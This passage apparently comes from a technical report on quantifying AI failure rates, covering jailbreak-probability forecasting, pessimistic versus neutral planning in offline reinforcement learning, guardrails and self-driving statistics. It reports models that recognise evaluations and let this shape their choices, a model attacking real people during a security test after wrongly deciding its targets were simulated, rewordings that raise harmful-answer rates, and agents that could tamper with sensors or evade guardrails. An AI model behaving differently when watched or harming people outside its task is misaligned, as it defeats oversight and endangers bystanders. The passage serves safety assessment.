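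The line implies that each tenfold increase in requests divides −ln p for the worst request by a fixed factor. Suppose the top 1% of requests in a test have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is 1.5. Dividing 9.2 by 1.5 twice gives 4.1, so the worst of 100,000 requests should have an elicitation probability of about 0.017.

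To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model generate up to 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results from much larger samples. As a baseline, they fitted a lognormal curve to all the test results, not just the highest. The table converts their average errors, which they report on a logarithmic scale, into factors.

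| Quantity forecast | Average error, straight line through the top ten | Average error, lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the requests | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of requests above a set elicitation probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 requests | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average error was calculated from the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but they are too rough to compare with an acceptance threshold unless the margin is very wide.

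The forecasts underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the lognormal curve. An assessor who used them as a pessimistic bound would therefore have had about 66% confidence, not 95%. Jones and colleagues do not give uncertainty ranges for their forecasts, but suggest adding them.

Later work found errors in the opposite direction. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested a forecast of this type on toxic prompts from real users, and the forecast underestimated the probability of an offensive reply for all eleven language models. The error has a random part and a part that depends on the shape of each model's tail. The second part can be large when users send a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, because the ten highest scores then come from the wrong kinds of request. The paper also shows that developers can train a model to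 make its failures easier to forecast, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

Elicitation probabilities are difficult to measure. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, there is a 95% chance that it won't appear in 500 tries. An altered version that gives the same answer one time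 in ten would produce it about 50 times in 500 tries, each with a weight of 1/1,000. In their experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights and depends on an automated judge of harm.

The results also show that sampling one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will eventually answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once when each was asked 10,000 times.

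The probability of failure also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 0.19 with the most dangerous wording. Tests that use one wording per request may therefore estimate the failure rate for that wording precisely but miss much higher rates for other wordings.

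Forecasts based on 30% of these rephrased requests accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. But the split was random, so different wordings of the same request appeared in both groups. New users will also ask about things that no test request covered, and forecasting the worst cases among those requests is harder.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) comes closer to real use. It simulates deployment to forecast how often models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series will misbehave after release, then checks the forecasts against about 1.3 million real conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions without seeing the outcomes. The comparison excludes some conversations, including those with file attachments, so it provides less evidence about them.

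### When a model may recognise the test

Both the mean and the bound assume that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. A braking system can behave differently only if test conditions differ from road conditions, but a capable language model may also behave differently because it detects signs that it is being tested.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report from December 2026, found that many of the properties that oversight of AI agents depends on are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

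A model can consider the possibility without behaving differently because of it. The model might also consider the possibility in real use, in which case the tests could still be representative. A safety case depends on the difference in failure rate between tests and use, which the 96% does not measure.

The failure bound could depend heavily on whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests, and in 960 of them its written reasoning mentions that it might be under evaluation. If that suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, the expected failure rate is 0.001 and the 95% bound is 0.003, as for the braking system. If an assessor can rely only on the other 40 tests, the expected rate is 0.024 and the bound is 0.07. Even those figures may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and the 40 tests may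 differ from real use in other ways.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Mythos 5.2 in which investigators read the model's internal states and a judge scored every transcript. The judge found that in 43% of transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the measured failure rate for this effect.

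Developers can also make the tests more realistic. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models were substantially less likely to consider that they might be under test there than in the standard version of the same tool. This should make the results more representative, although the models could also have become less likely to mention their suspicions.

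During a security test in July 2026, another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. A safety case should therefore not discount failures even if the model suspected a test, but it may have to discount tests the model passed while suspecting one.

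An assessor can include this doubt in the distribution for θ. Suppose a model has passed a million tests, but the assessor still gives some probability to the tests being unrepresentative, in which case the failure rate in use would be 0.1.

| Remaining probability that the tests are unrepresentative | Expected failure rate | Bayesian 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| 3% | 0.003 | 0.000004 |
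| 10% | 0.01 | 0.1 |

As in the hidden-fault example, a small doubt raises the expected rate sharply but barely moves the bound until the doubt exceeds 5%, when the bound jumps. The assessor cannot determine how large the doubt should be, or whether 0.1 is the right failure rate, by running more tests of the same kind. Both questions require other evidence, such as how earlier models' test results compared with their behaviour after release.

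## Optimism and pessimism in planning with learned models

An AI agent that plans its actions faces a version of the assessor's problem. It has seen only part of its environment, so several models of that environment fit its data but predict different results for untried actions. The agent can judge each plan by its average outcome across those models or by its outcome under an unfavourable one. It can also use a favourable model, which would make no sense in a safety case but helps an agent that is still exploring.

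### Three planning objectives

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect a numerical reward that its designer defines. A learned model of the environment is usually a neural network that takes a situation and an action and predicts the next situation and the reward. To plan, the agent runs the model forward many times, adds up the predicted rewards along each simulated sequence, and favours the actions that lead to high totals. The resulting rule for choosing actions is its policy.

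Developers often represent uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks mostly agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are thin. The standard deviation of their predictions is a common measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Let J(π, m) be the expected total reward of policy π if model m is correct, M the set of plausible models, and p the posterior over them. The three objectives are:

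- optimistic planning: choose π to maximise the highest J(π, m) over all m in M;
- neutral planning: choose π to maximise the average of J(π, m), weighted by p;
- pessimistic planning: choose π to maximise the lowest J(π, m) over all m in M.

J already averages over chance events, so the objectives differ only in how they treat epistemic uncertainty. The pessimistic objective applies the maxmin rule to models of the environment.

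Suppose a delivery robot can take a familiar road, cross a park or cross a building site. Three models fit its data equally well and predict these rewards per trip:

| Route | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Best | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Park | 8 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Building site | 10 | 4 | −5 | 10 | 3 | −5 |

An optimistic robot crosses the building site, a neutral one crosses the park and a pessimistic one stays on the road.

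### Why exploration favours optimism and fixed data favour pessimism

Now suppose the robot makes 100 trips, and a single trip through the park or the site reveals which model is right. An optimistic robot tries the site first and then switches to the best route. Its average total over the three models is 729, and its total under the worst model is 490. A robot that never leaves the road gets 500 under every model. The optimistic robot therefore gets at most 10 less than the robot that stays on the road, because a wrong guess lasts for only one trip.

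A neutral planner can do slightly better if it takes into account what it will learn. It tries the park first, where it loses less than at the site if model 3 is right, and averages 732. But calculating the value of information this way is hard in realistic environments. Optimism requires less computation and also leads the agent to try actions it knows little about.

If the robot has to commit to one route for all 100 trips, the site is worth only 300 on average and −500 at worst. This is closer to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records, and cannot try anything before deployment. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes the difference in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data represent the situations that a policy would lead to. Pessimism protects an offline agent from gaps in coverage that an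 exploring agent could fill by collecting more data.

The park still has the best average, so the example doesn't yet show why an offline agent should be pessimistic rather than neutral. The usual reason is that planning tends to select actions whose value the model overestimates. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and the model's estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The action with the highest estimate will then appear to be worth about 1.5 on average. An exploring agent would soon discover the mistake by trying the action, but an offline agent is deployed with the mistake uncorrected.

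Finding the worst plausible model for every policy usually takes too much computation, so developers use penalties instead. *MOPO* and *MOReL*, two influential methods from 2020, steer the agent away from situations outside its data. A common version of this approach, described in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replaces the predicted reward r with r − λu, where u is the model's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

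In the robot example, applying the penalty to the totals makes the road score better than the park once λ exceeds about 0.46. A negative λ turns the penalty into a bonus for uncertainty, and the building site scores highest once the bonus exceeds about 0.75 standard deviations. The choice of λ therefore determines which of the three kinds of planning the formula produces.

### Neutral planning on 33 datasets

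Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether offline agents need pessimism. They begin with a slot machine that has two arms. The dataset contains only pulls of the first arm, which pays out half the time. The models in the agent's ensemble disagree about ten times as much on the second arm. At test time, the agent gets 100 pulls.

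With a large enough penalty, the agent never pulls the unseen arm, however good that arm is. The neutral agent tries it briefly and then keeps whichever arm seems better. If an agent pulls the unseen arm ten times before deciding, it would get about 90 payouts when that arm pays 90% of the time, compared with 50 for the pessimistic agent. It would get about 46 when the arm pays only 10% of the time, so it risks losing about four payouts for a chance to gain about 40. The possible loss would be much larger if one pull of a bad arm could destroy the machine.

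Ni and colleagues then built NEUBAY, a neutral planner for simulated robots. It trains 100 models and samples one for each imagined sequence, so that the policy learns to do well on average across the ensemble. The policy also uses the history of the episode so far, which lets it adapt when the real environment resembles some models more than others.

Removing the penalty brought back the problem of overestimated rewards. An agent usually estimates the value of an action by adding up the model's predicted rewards for the next H steps and using a second network to estimate everything after that. The second network's estimate is the part most prone to being too high, and it is weighted by γᴴ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 95% after 5 steps but only 5% after 300. NEUBAY therefore uses very long imagined sequences, often of several hundred steps,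 and stops one when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. This avoids relying on the models where they are most uncertain, without penalising uncertainty.

The researchers tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from the D4RL and NeoRL benchmarks. The tasks include running, handling objects with a robotic hand and navigating a maze. The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best pessimistic method that also uses a learned model.

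| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, D4RL | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Running, NeoRL | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY set a new best average score on seven datasets, and three of those improvements were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 13 of the 33 datasets, but its average score was below the leading pessimistic method's in every group. On the D4RL running tasks, it was only 3.5 points behind that method and about ten points ahead of *MOPO*.

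NEUBAY's performance varied widely with the kind of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, and on 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage. With narrow data, the models must extrapolate in more situations, and Ni and colleagues suggest that their ensemble may represent the resulting uncertainty poorly.

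Comparing different methods does not isolate the effect of pessimism, because the methods also differ in many other design choices. Ni and colleagues isolated it by adding penalties to NEUBAY and changing nothing else.

| Penalty strength | Running, D4RL | Running, NeoRL | Robotic hand, 3 tasks | Maze, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
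| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

No single penalty clearly improved the average in any group, and strong penalties lowered it substantially. In the maze, even a weak penalty ruined performance, so a lack of pessimism cannot be the reason NEUBAY lost there. The comparison does favour the version without a penalty, because the researchers had tuned the other settings for it. Some individual tasks also needed a penalty. On one hopping-robot dataset, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

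These results are good evidence that high average reward does not always require pessimism. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because the score measures reward and the benchmarks have no separate limit on harm. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back penalties in safety-critical uses.

### Between the average and the worst case

Other recent methods keep some pessimism but make it adjustable. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) criticises an approach that ranks the models by how well the policy would do under each and plans with the k-th worst. The k-th worst model is a percentile of the ensemble, and planning with it leaves out every other model, just as a 95% bound on θ leaves out how bad the remaining 5% is.

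Their alternative averages over the k worst models. A model that predicts a value of q gets a weight proportional to e^(−q/λ), where λ now controls how even the weights are. With equal weights, this average is the conditional value at risk. The two worst models for the park predict 7 and 3. Equal weights give the park a value of 5, the same as the road. With λ = 4, the worse model gets 73% of the weight and the park's value falls to about 4.1, so the robot takes the road. Lin and colleagues prove that planning becomes less pessimistic as k rises. Their method applies the weights at every step of a plan rather than once to the total.

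A developer can also wait until deployment to choose between optimism and pessimism. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off* trained a range of policies on fixed data, from one that maximised predicted reward to one that minimised uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy did best when the robot faced the task it had trained on, but the most optimistic did best on a new task with different physics and rewards. The same reversal appeared in four other controlled settings. The paper's method, HiP3, keeps the whole range of policies and learns during deployment which one to use in each situation. This works when the consequences of trying a wrong policy are tolerable.

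*Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines pessimism with averaging. It trains a cautious policy offline, and the agent considers only the actions this policy proposes. During deployment, the agent updates its beliefs about the environment and chooses among those actions by averaging over what it still doesn't know. This improved the performance of several cautious policies.

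### Blocking actions with a cautious theory

A planner can also keep its objective unchanged and pass each proposed action to a separate check, often called a guardrail. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that blocks an action when an upper bound on its probability of harm exceeds a threshold. The paper compares the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. Averaging the members' predictions can hide a danger that only the correct member sees. The highest prediction is at least as high as the correct member's, but it may come from a member whose theory is barely plausible.

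The first bound uses the cautious theory, which is the one with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. With enough independent observations, the true theory becomes the most probable one. The cautious theory is then no more probable than the true theory, so for its product to be at least as high, it must predict at least as much harm. The result requires the true theory to be among the candidates from the start, and it does not give the number of observations needed.

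The second bound allows observations that depend on each other, as they do when an agent's past actions affect what it sees. Theories are ranked from most to least probable, and a theory is kept if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

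Suppose four theories make different predictions about an action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.0020 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |

The posterior average is the sum of the products, about 0.012. The first bound uses theory D and gives 0.9. For the second, α = 0.1 keeps only A and B and gives 0.002, α = 0.03 adds C and gives 0.05, and α = 0.005 keeps all four and gives 0.9. With a threshold of 0.01, a guardrail that uses the average blocks the action, whereas one that uses the second bound with α = 0.1 allows it. The second bound is meant to be cautious, but its caution depends on which theories count as plausible.

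Bengio and colleagues compared these guardrails in a simulated game with ten slot machine arms. Each arm's average payout depends on its known features and on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. A payout above a certain level makes the machine explode, so an agent seeking high payouts favours the most dangerous arms. The researchers tested each guardrail in 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls.

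The posterior average prevented all explosions when the threshold was low, but the agent died often when it was higher. The second cautious bound blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, which kept both deaths and rewards low, and blocked very little when α was close to 1. At intermediate values it performed much like the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The experiment shows no general advantage for the cautious bound over the average in this game.

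The guarantee is difficult to use partly because it requires a very small α. Each list has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, and the guardrail is extremely conservative at that level. With more possible theories, α would have to be even smaller. The threshold also applies to each action separately, so the risk accumulates. If every pull has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 pulls is 93%, and at 1% per pull it is still 22%.

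The experiment also found that at high values of α, the bound still overestimated harm for most actions, because most actions were fairly safe. But it usually underestimated harm for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5. An agent that seeks high payouts will pick those actions more often than a random sample would, so how often the bound holds overall is a poor guide to how well it will work in use.

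The cautious approach has a clearer advantage when the data cannot distinguish two theories. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm occurs and the other predicts whether the sensors record harm. As long as the sensors work, both predict the same observations, so their relative probabilities don't change. If α is small enough, both theories stay in the set, and the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to tamper with the sensors even if the second theory, which predicts no recorded harm, is much more probable.

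Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including excessive caution, the computation needed to search for a cautious theory before every action, and the possibility that the agent will learn to find actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

Later work from an overlapping group relies on an approximate posterior average with a safety margin. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that predicts whether statements are true and has no goals of its own. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold amount. An increase of 0.69 doubles the odds, which takes the probability of harm, p, from 0.001 to 0.002, or from 0.2 to 0.33. A safety case would therefore need the starting probability as well as the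 increase.

Many small increases could also add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects accumulated, the odds would rise by a factor of about 150. The paper acknowledges that limits on single answers do not automatically limit the total, and leaves developers to establish how the two are related.

Its main theorem states that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. The paper argues that both quantities should be small but says that neither can be computed directly in practice, so the theorem does not yet supply a number for a safety case. To illustrate how rare dangerous predictors might be, the paper supposes that causing serious harm would take 10,000 separate misjudgements, each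 with a 1% chance, which gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ if they are independent. The theorem does not assume independence, and a single shared blind spot could cause all 10,000 misjudgements at once.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about safety

An agent that has to explore safely can be optimistic about reward, which leads it to explore wherever reward might be high, and pessimistic about safety. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the standard rule: among the policies that meet the safety requirement under a pessimistic estimate, the agent chooses the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. Early in learning, there may be no policy that meets the requirement, because the agent knows too little to rule out danger anywhere.

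Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoid this problem by starting with a backup policy that is safe under every plausible model, though it may earn little reward. Their method, SOOPER, gives each episode a safety budget. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then switching to the backup policy for the rest of the episode. If the total is below the budget, the agent may take the action; otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

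Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. An action with a pessimistic future cost of 5 is allowed because the total is 9, but a future cost of 7 would bring the total to 11, and the backup policy would take over. SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost so that it doesn't have to search for the worst model each time. Wendl and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty gives an upper bound on the worst case. The agent can still try dangerous plans inside its learned model, where mistakes harm nobody.

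Under the paper's assumptions, SOOPER keeps the expected cost of every episode within the budget with probability at least 1 − δ. The expected cost averages over chance events, while the confidence level covers uncertainty about the environment. The equivalent in a safety case would be a limit on θ and a stated confidence that θ is below it. The weak point is the backup policy, because the guarantee fails if that policy is unsafe in conditions that none of the plausible models include.

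Some work in this field uses optimistic safety estimates. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) considers tasks where the safety limit is uncertain and allows an optimistic estimate of it when some risk is acceptable in exchange for faster learning. The total violation then grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it grew with the square root, for example, it might be 10 after 100 episodes and 100 after 10,000, so the average per episode would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. That may be acceptable for exceeding a data quota, but it's a poor guarantee for collisions because the total still rises and the violations come mostly at the start.

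### Choosing the best of ten candidates

Developers usually train many versions of an agent, with different penalties or random starting points, and keep the best. Ni and colleagues followed the common practice of tuning two settings for each dataset by performance in the real test environment and reporting the best result. The methods they compared against were tuned and reported the same way, so the ranking may still be fair, but the scores are probably too high.

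The same selection can invalidate a bound on a failure rate. Suppose a developer has ten candidates, each with θ = 0.03, and gives each one 100 independent tests. A single candidate has a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%, chance of a clean record. The chance that at least one of the ten has a clean record is 1 − (1 − 0.048)¹⁰, or about 39%. The developer would naturally choose that candidate and report the classical 95% bound for 100 clean tests, which is 0.0295 and therefore below the true rate. This procedure produces a false bound about 39% of the time, instead of the intended maximum of 5%.

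The errors are mostly small. If all ten candidates had θ = 0.05, the chance that at least one had a clean record would be about 6%, and at θ = 0.1 it would be about 0.03%. Selecting among ten candidates can therefore make a bound somewhat too low but is unlikely to make a very bad system look safe, though the risk is greater when selecting among thousands.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, each needs a 99.5% bound instead of a 95% bound. Solving (1 − b)¹⁰⁰ = 0.005 gives b ≈ 0.052.

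| Candidates | Chance of a clean record if every θ is 0.03 | Corrected bound after 100 clean tests | Clean tests needed for a bound of 0.0295 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 0.030 | 100 |
| 10 | 39% | 0.052 | 177 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.073 | 254 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.094 | 331 |

The number of tests per candidate rises slowly, by about 77 for every tenfold increase in candidates. Choosing a candidate on the first tests and giving only that one 100 new tests often takes fewer tests than applying the correction. The ordinary bound applies to the new results because they did not affect the choice. With ten candidates, this takes 1,100 tests in total instead of 1,770.

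Whether a correction is necessary depends on how the decision uses the results. *CIVeX* (2026), a method for checking actions that AI agents want to take in software systems, considers several possible causal models and allows an action only if a lower bound on its benefit is at least zero under every model. Because the true model is among them, a harmful action can pass only if the bound for that model is wrong, so no correction is needed. If approval under any one model were enough, the permitted error would have to be divided by the number of models. Choosing a candidate because it has the only clean record is like this second case, so it needs a correction.

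A correct posterior mean needs no correction for selection. Suppose half of all candidates have θ = 0.03 and half have θ = 0.001. By Bayes' theorem, a candidate with 100 clean tests has a 5% chance of being bad and an expected failure rate of about 0.0024. These figures are the same whether the developer tested one candidate or picked this one from several with clean records. The choice depends only on test results that the posterior already includes, so it adds no information about the candidate's θ.

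The same reasoning protects a Bayesian bound from selection effects, so selection is not in itself a reason to prefer the mean. Classical estimates and bounds lack this protection. In a related result, *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) shows that a Bayesian decision rule remains optimal on average under its prior even if the losses depend on the data.

However, "correct" is a demanding condition. If the assessor applies a uniform prior to the chosen candidate alone, the mean after 100 tests without a failure is 0.0098. In the original example every candidate has θ = 0.03, so this is about a third of the true rate. The assessor could detect the error from the other candidates' records. Suppose the other nine failed 28 times in their 900 tests. An assessor who believes that all ten share about the same failure rate would pool the results and get a mean of 29/1002, or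 about 0.029.

An assessor who sees only the selected candidate's record cannot make that adjustment. Candidates from the same training process usually resemble each other, so the rejected candidates' failures are evidence about the selected one. A developer should therefore report how many candidates it tested and how each one did, whichever failure-rate bound the safety case uses.

Selection also explains why neutral planning can fail in practice. An agent that averages over a correct posterior does not systematically overestimate its chosen plan, even after comparing millions of plans, but an ensemble of neural networks only approximates that posterior. If all the networks share a mistake that makes a bad plan look good, the planner is likely to choose that plan. Uncertainty penalties based on disagreement among the networks do not solve this problem, because the networks agree where they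 share a mistake.

### Certifying a cautious agent

An agent plans under uncertainty about its environment, and how optimistic or pessimistic it is helps determine its failure rate, θ. An assessor's pessimism when certifying the finished agent concerns uncertainty about θ itself. Under a uniform prior on θ, a cautious braking policy and a reckless one that both pass the same 1,000 representative tests have the same expected failure rate. The cautious policy's expected failure rate is lower only if its caution justifies a better prior.

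A developer can therefore combine the attitudes freely. *CORA* (2026) puts a cautious gate in front of an agent that operates mobile phone apps. The gate scores the risk of each proposed action and blocks those above a cut-off. *CORA* sets the cut-off by conformal risk control, which guarantees an average rate rather than giving a high-confidence bound.

The guarantee counts harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, including the blocked ones. If the gate blocks 90% of proposals, a 1% rate across all proposals could mean that 10% of the actions the agent carries out are harmful. *CIVeX* also distinguishes these rates, and its guarantee limits the probability that an action is both harmful and carried out, not the share of carried-out actions that are harmful. A safety case needs to define a demand clearly enough to show which rate its threshold limits.

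High benchmark scores cannot fill this gap. Ni and colleagues evaluated NEUBAY with six trained agents per dataset and ran each agent for 20 episodes. Even if one of those agents had completed all 20 without a fall, the classical 95% upper bound on its failure rate per episode would be 0.14. Average reward can also rise while safety gets worse. An agent that scores 110 in 99 of 100 episodes and crashes with a score of 0 in the other averages about 109, so it would outrank an agent that always scores 100 and never crashes.

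Theoretical guarantees about reward have a similar limitation. Steier recommends deploying a learned policy only when a certificate shows that its expected reward is close enough to the best achievable. The certificate helps decide whether the agent has learned enough. But if the best possible policy fails once in 100 demands, a policy with nearly the same expected reward may fail just as often.

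When an agent adapts during use, as NEUBAY does, its failure rate can change within an episode. Suppose an agent explores for ten steps with a failure rate of 0.01 per step and then settles to 0.0001. Its average rate is about 0.0011 per step over episodes of 100 steps, but about 0.005, nearly five times as high, over episodes of 20 steps. An assessor who tested the agent in long episodes and deployed it in short ones would underestimate both the mean and the bound. The assessor can avoid this error by treating a whole episode as one demand and testing episodes of the length expected in use.

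## Evidence from the operation of self-driving vehicles

Self-driving cars are the fullest real-world test of whether a safety case should use the expected failure rate or a pessimistic bound. Their software is learned, their crashes, injuries and deaths can be counted, and the rates for human drivers provide a natural acceptance threshold. They have also driven enough to provide a lot of data. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. In most of this section, a demand is one mile and a failure is a death or a crash of a stated severity.

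### How many miles it takes to match human drivers

In 2013, the United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show that they were at least this safe. Zhao and colleagues recount the calculation. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would complete n miles without a death with probability (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ. For 95% classical confidence, this has to equal 0.05, so

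n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

"Driving to Safety" (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States. A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take more than 12 years to drive that far. The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk and that neither the cars nor the roads change. It ignores anything engineers knew before the driving began.

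Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, add such knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. Their assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers and says nothing about the other 10%. As before, the worst case for confidence puts that 10% just above the threshold, here the human death rate. The starting odds in favour of the cars are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Clean driving has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes

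n = ln 2.1 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles.

With only 10% initial confidence, the required distance is 476 million miles. At 50% it is 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure, and at 95% it is zero, because the assessor already has the required confidence. The saving therefore comes from the initial belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest this belief could rest on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Even so, 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement is a lot to claim before a car has driven on public roads.

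Judging by the expected death rate would require far fewer miles:

| Starting belief | Clean miles until the expected rate matches human drivers | Clean miles until the 95% bound does |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 92 million | 275 million |
| 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement, worst case otherwise | 3.6 million | 69 million |
| 10% confidence in a hundredfold improvement, worst case otherwise | 102 million | 476 million |

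These figures assume that nobody dies. One death raises the classical requirement from 275 million to 435 million miles, but the conservative one from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. In the worst case, good cars almost never kill anyone (Zhao and colleagues allow a death rate as low as one in 10¹⁵ miles), so a single death is strong evidence that the cars being tested are not good ones.

### The confidence horizon

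A developer can't drive 275 million miles before launch, but it can start with a few cars. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask how likely the fleet is to have any mishap, meaning an accident that the self-driving system causes, over a limited future period. The decision-maker chooses an acceptable probability of a mishap, and the confidence horizon is how much more the fleet can drive without exceeding that probability.

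Suppose an assessor gives probability P to the system never causing a mishap and specifies nothing else. After a clean record of length T, the probability that the next kT of driving will also be clean is at least the lowest value of

[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x],

where x, which can be anything from 0 to 1, is the chance that a faulty system would have produced the clean record. With P = 0.8 and k = 3, the lowest value is about 0.90. An assessor who requires 90% confidence can therefore approve three times as much driving as the fleet has already completed.

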